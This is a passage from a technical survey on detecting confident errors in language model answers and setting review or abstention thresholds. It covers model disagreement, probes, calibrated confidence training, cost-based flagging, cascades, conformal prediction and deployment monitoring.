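| None | 69.3% | 28.8% | 7.3% | 71% |
| 1 of 3 | 58.8% | 12.0% | 4.3% | 83% |
| 2 of 3 | 47.2% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 88% |
| 3 of 3 | 31.1% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 92% |

The first three percentages in each row are shares of all questions. Requiring all three votes removed 84% of the high-confidence errors, but it also rejected more than half of the correct answers.

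Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answers as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than chance would predict, and each model gave these answers consistently across repeated samples. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since all four models gave the same answer to one question and it differed from the key.

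*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to calculate the perplexity of the first model's answer, so the second model doesn't have to generate an answer itself. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had a higher AUROC than the first model's entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs. An open-weight model could therefore check answers from a service that returns only text.

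Disagreement between models can also supplement repeated sampling. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds the two signals and reports better results than sampling alone. It warns that models with similar training data may agree too often, which would make the combined uncertainty score too low.

### Probes on hidden states

A correctness probe is a small classifier trained on graded answers to predict errors from a model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues compared probes with other detectors on four models and two question sets. In one test, all the wrong answers were stable errors, and in the other, they all varied between samples. The table gives the range of AUROC values.

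| Detector | Stable errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same probe, combined with a second model's | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than chance here because Tan and colleagues selected stable errors, where the model's repeated answers agreed. If every error has an entropy of 0 and 30% of correct answers have a higher entropy, the AUROC is 0.35, compared with 0.5 for chance.

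The last row uses a weighted average of the scores from two probes. One of the probes is trained on the hidden states of a second model that reads the first model's answer. Larger second models generally helped more.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) explains why probes may fail on some stable errors. It finds that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether that information is true. When a false association causes an error, the model's hidden states largely overlap with those for correct answers. The overlap is not complete, since Tan and colleagues' probes did much better than chance on stable errors. However, their results depend on which errors the questions produced.

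### Confidence stated in words

Without special training, stated confidence is a poor way to detect wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. In Xu and colleagues' TriviaQA test, about 92% of Mistral-7B's wrong answers had a stated confidence above the average for its correct answers.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence p between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward was 2p − p² if the answer was correct and −p² if it was wrong. This is 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being correct.

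| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Share of errors with confidence above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The model was wrong on most of these questions, so lowering its confidence on every answer would have removed many confident errors. The trained model also learned to tell some correct answers from wrong ones, since its Brier score of 0.166 is better than the 0.230 that a constant confidence of 0.358 would give.

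Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a warning marker during its reasoning, so that a program could look up information before the final answer. The reward penalised wrong answers without a marker most heavily. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that had a marker rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose from 18% to 29%.

The researchers didn't separate errors that repeated across samples from errors that varied, so these results don't show how many repeated errors the training caught.

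## Setting a threshold and acting on a flag

A team that uses a confidence score has to choose a threshold below which the system flags an answer, then decide what to do with flagged answers. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed error would do compared with the effort of checking an answer.

### Calculating the threshold from costs

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being wrong, an error that nobody catches costs E, and a review costs R and always corrects the error. Releasing the answer without review costs pE on average, so a review is worthwhile when

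pE > R, or equivalently p > R / E

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the system should flag every answer with an error probability above 0.10, which means a confidence below 0.90. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probabilities, uses the same rule with the cost of an error set to 1. An error probability of 0.30 then justifies a review that costs 0.20 but not one that costs 0.40.

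Reviewers also miss errors. If they correct only a share k of the errors in the answers they review, the threshold rises to R / (kE), because each review corrects fewer errors on average. If k is 0.8, a threshold of 0.10 rises to 0.125.

The rule works only if p comes from a calibrated score, so any recalibration has to come first. Remaining errors matter most near the threshold. As *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out, an error that crosses the threshold changes the decision, while a larger error that stays on one side may change nothing. With a threshold of 0.10, estimating 0.60 as 0.30 still sends the answer to review, but estimating 0.12 as 0.09 releases an answer that needed review.

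### A worked example

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 150 are wrong. It flags 200, including 90 of the wrong ones, which leaves 60 errors among the other 800 (7.5%). Each review costs 1 unit and always corrects any error.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors released | Total if an error costs 10 | Total if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 150 | 1,500 | 450 |
| Review flagged answers | 200 | 60 | 800 | 380 |
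| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged answers is the cheapest of the three policies if an error costs between about 2.2 and 13.3 times as much as a review. If an error costs less than that, reviewing nothing is cheapest, and if it costs more, reviewing every answer is cheapest.

A different threshold might lower the total cost further. If an error costs 10 and the next 100 most doubtful answers contain 15 errors, reviewing them costs 100 and saves 150, so the total falls from 800 to 750.

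If the system withholds flagged answers instead of sending them for review, users lose 110 correct answers along with the 90 wrong ones. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls this loss "lost value". The paper tested a method in which the model questions itself. In tests on eleven models, with a confidence threshold of 0.90, this method withheld 12.3% of answers and reduced the average rate of wrong answers by 32.1%.

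Any method that answers fewer questions would achieve some of that reduction. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that even withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate. In the worked example, withholding a random 200 answers would reduce the expected number of errors from 150 to 120, although 15% of the released answers would still be wrong. A fair comparison between two methods therefore requires both to answer the same share of questions.

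### Putting a price on an error

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines the price of an error as the amount an organisation would pay to avoid it. The paper also puts prices on delay and on giving no answer.

Their medical example shows how uncertain such a price can be. They assume that a malpractice case costs $500,000, that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that two thirds of these lawsuits are over genuine errors. This gives about $333 per error, but they also give an estimate of about $1,000. Both figures leave out harm to patients who never sue.

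If a review costs $5, the flagging threshold is an error probability of 1.5% at the lower cost per error and 0.5% at the higher one. A team unsure of the cost per error can calculate the threshold for several values and see how much the number of reviews changes.

### Allowing for chance when choosing a threshold

Some teams set the threshold from a limit on the error rate instead of a cost. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes the aim as accepting as many answers as possible while keeping the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen limit.

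The error rate in a graded sample may be lower than the true rate. If the 800 unflagged answers in the example are a random test sample, 60 errors are compatible with a true rate of up to 9.2%, using a one-sided 95% limit. This assumes that the team fixed the threshold before looking at the sample. *I-CALM* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence limits are not valid when someone picks a threshold after scanning many. With ten candidate thresholds, the simplest correction is to use a 99.5% limit for each, which raises the upper limit here to 10.2%.

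Learn then Test is a more general method. For each candidate threshold, it uses graded data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it keeps the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The tests correct for the number of candidates.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) compared ways of setting a threshold for models that choose among options supplied by the user. A threshold chosen from the observed error rate alone missed its accuracy target in 147 of 190 evaluations, while Learn then Test met it in all of them. But on newly collected questions, methods with a statistical safety margin met the target in only four of six cases, and Learn then Test was among those that missed it.

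### Matching the response to the cause

A flag shows that an answer is doubtful, but the best response depends on why.

| Cause | Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous or lacks a detail | Ask the user a clarifying question | Annoying if the meaning was obvious |
| The model lacks a fact that a document could supply | Retrieve evidence and answer again | The documents may be wrong or irrelevant |
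| Different reasoning chains reach different conclusions | Use a stronger model | Higher cost, and the models may share an error |
| The answer depends on wording or the order of options | Send it to a person | Slow and expensive |
| No available source or reviewer can settle the question | Withhold the answer | The user gets nothing |
| The question has several correct answers | Deliver one of them | The system must first check that it is valid |

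Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the uncertainty comes from the question itself. If the user is available, asking a clarifying question is usually better, because the answer can remove the ambiguity. The harm an error would cause can also justify departing from the table. For example, an agent about to delete files should ask a person first, whatever the cause of its uncertainty.

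A system can answer more questions if it tries a second method on uncertain cases before abstaining. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tested this on models that grade other models' answers. Sending uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation produced more verdicts than abstaining immediately, and the observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration. The method sets the thresholds for the two modes together. A threshold chosen for ordinary answers may not suit answers written after retrieval.

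### When to use a stronger model

A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first and passes it to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence is low. Suppose the cheap model costs $0.001 per question and the stronger one $0.010, and the cascade passes on 20% of questions. The cascade then costs an average of $0.003 per question, $0.007 less than using the stronger model for everything. If the cascade is wrong 9% of the time and the stronger model 5%, the saving is worthwhile only when an error costs less than about $0.18.

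Zellinger and Thomson found a similar break-even point on difficult maths problems, where the large model alone often did better than a cascade once an error cost as little as $0.10. The result depended on how well the first model's confidence identified its errors. A cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which did comparatively poorly on its own, beat the large model for error costs up to $10,000.

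A cascade can also abstain before it reaches the last model. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) sets two confidence thresholds for every model except the last. The system returns the answer if confidence is above the higher threshold, passes the question to the next model if it is between the two, and abstains if it is below the lower one. This saves money because small and large models often have low confidence on the same questions.

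### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction starts from a target, such as including the right answer 90% of the time, and finds a threshold that meets it. The model's probabilities don't need to be calibrated. For multiple-choice questions, the method works like this:

1. **Calibration set.** Collect n questions with known answers, for example 99.
2. **Score.** For each question, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
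3. **Quantile.** Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted miss rate. With α at 0.10, this is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. **Prediction set.** For a new question, return every option whose score is at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If the options have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains the first two.

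The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 old scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the set includes the correct option. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new questions is equally likely.

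The 90% is an average across all questions, so if one question in six is hard, the sets could contain the right answer for 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones and still meet the target.

The guarantee also applies to the sets, not to answers that a system later selects from them. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses this distinction. Suppose a system creates one set for each of 1,000 questions, and 100 of the sets miss the right answer. The system delivers an answer only when the set has a single member. If 400 sets have a single member and all 100 misses are among them, 25% of the delivered answers are wrong.

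### Returning a set of answers

Free-text questions have no fixed list of options, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling answers. Their program adds each new answer unless its quality score is too low or it is too similar to an earlier one, and it stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. The Learn then Test method chooses the three thresholds together.

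The number of samples needed depends on how often the model is right. If each independent sample had a 40% chance of being correct, five samples would have a 92% chance of including a correct answer. In practice, the chance for each sample is unknown and varies between questions, so the program has to learn its stopping rule from graded examples.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA questions with LLaMA-13B, an older open model, allowing up to 20 samples. Averaged over 100 trials, the share of sets without an acceptable answer never exceeded the target. Stopping rules based on token probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half as large as those from drawing a fixed number of samples. A strict target may be impossible to reach within 20 samples, for example if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

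*Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that reduces the total number of samples by drawing more for harder questions than for easier ones. On questions about text in photographs, the method needed 28% to 44% fewer samples than fixed sampling to produce sets of the same size.

### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a program that deletes claims from longer answers until the remaining text is likely to be entirely correct. The program scores each claim by how many of five fresh samples support it. For every graded answer, it finds how high the threshold must be for all the remaining claims to be true. For instance, if three samples support the highest-scoring false claim, the threshold must be above three. The program then takes a quantile of these thresholds,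 as in the multiple-choice method.

On GPT-4 biographies, the program removed around half of the claims, which raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, it removed his birth date, birthplace and award nominations but kept his employer and his work as an author. On maths problems, removing about 10% of the steps raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

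Each dataset had only 50 graded answers. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split each dataset into halves for calibration and testing, the measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A team with so few graded answers could easily miss its target on a particular test.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more serious limits when they applied claim removal to answers that models wrote with reference documents. At strict targets, the filter often left little or nothing, and an empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims. A team should therefore also report how many answers are empty and how many still answer the question.

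Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones that the calibration set didn't contain, and factuality fell well below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored factuality but left many more answers empty.

### When the system changes after calibration

The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the model's weights stay the same. In the multiple-choice example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the second option's probability from 0.20 to 0.07. The old threshold would now exclude that option, even if it is the right answer.

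Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested such changes on eight small models. They varied the temperature and the quantization, which is the numerical precision of the stored weights. On MMLU-Pro, with a target of 90%, these were the average shares of sets that contained the right answer:

| Calibration settings | Sets containing the right answer |
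|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different, average of eleven combinations | 63.9% |
| Different, worst combination for each model | 50.8% |

The effect was much smaller on some other datasets, and for some models a mismatch even raised the share above the target. If the settings may vary, a team can calibrate each combination separately and use the most cautious threshold. This met the target in nearly all the main tests but produced larger sets.

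The threshold also needs to be checked again when the model version changes. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* distinguishes an inherited threshold, chosen for the old model, from one chosen again for the new model. Testing both on the new model shows whether only the threshold is out of date or the scores themselves have become less useful for identifying errors.

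### Other failures in use

**Resampling until an answer passes.** A program that rejects a flagged answer and tries again gives wrong answers more chances to get through. Suppose the model doesn't know the answer, and each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing the check. Allowing up to ten attempts raises the chance of releasing a wrong answer from 10% to 65%. Quach and colleagues also sample repeatedly, but they calibrate the stopping rule and return the whole set of answers. Tests of any system that retries should include the retries.

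Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research showing that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident. Readers could similarly trust an answer because it has no flag. In the worked example, suppose readers used to catch 70% of the 150 errors, so 45 got past them. If they now check only flagged answers, 60 get past them, and the flags have made the system less safe. If readers used to catch only 30%, the flags reduce the number of missed errors from 105 to 60. The interface should avoid marking unflagged answers as "verified".

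**Unequal performance across languages or groups.** The worked example could hide a large difference between two languages:

| Language | Answers | Flagged | Wrong and unflagged | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 100 (12.5%) | 30 | 4.3% |
| B | 200 | 100 (50%) | 30 | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 60 | 7.5% |

Speakers of language B wait for a review four times as often, and the unflagged answers they get are still seven times as likely to be wrong. If an error counts as a loss of 10, reviewing every answer in language B would lower the total loss from 800 to 600.

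Brom found that a threshold chosen on English text can transfer poorly to other languages. With such a threshold, Jev, a commercial model that selects from listed options, met a 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other locales (combinations of language and region). Ordinary typing mistakes also made a threshold chosen on clean text miss its target. Users who make more typing mistakes, such as people writing in a second language, may therefore get less reliable answers.

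### A monitoring routine

1. Log the model version, prompt, settings, score and flag for every answer, along with the result of any review.
2. Track the flag rate each week. With 1,000 answers and a usual rate of 20%, chance alone will usually keep it between 17.5% and 22.5%. A larger change is a reason to investigate.
3. Grade a random sample of unflagged answers, since a steady flag rate can't reveal stable errors. If 15 of 200 are wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 12%, so it may take several weeks of samples to detect a small change.
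4. Compare flag rates and error rates by language, topic and user group, with extra grading for small groups.
5. Repeat the test on the saved graded questions after every change to the system, and at regular intervals in case the provider has changed something without notice.
6. If the error rate exceeds the limit, send more answers to review until a new threshold has passed a test on fresh graded answers.

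Brom ran an exploratory comparison of several ways to respond to gradual changes in the incoming data. When the changes made the model less accurate, rechecking the threshold in every time window met the accuracy target most often. In the preregistered test, a more elaborate system that decided when to retrain the model did not meet its criterion for success and cost about the same as recalibration alone.
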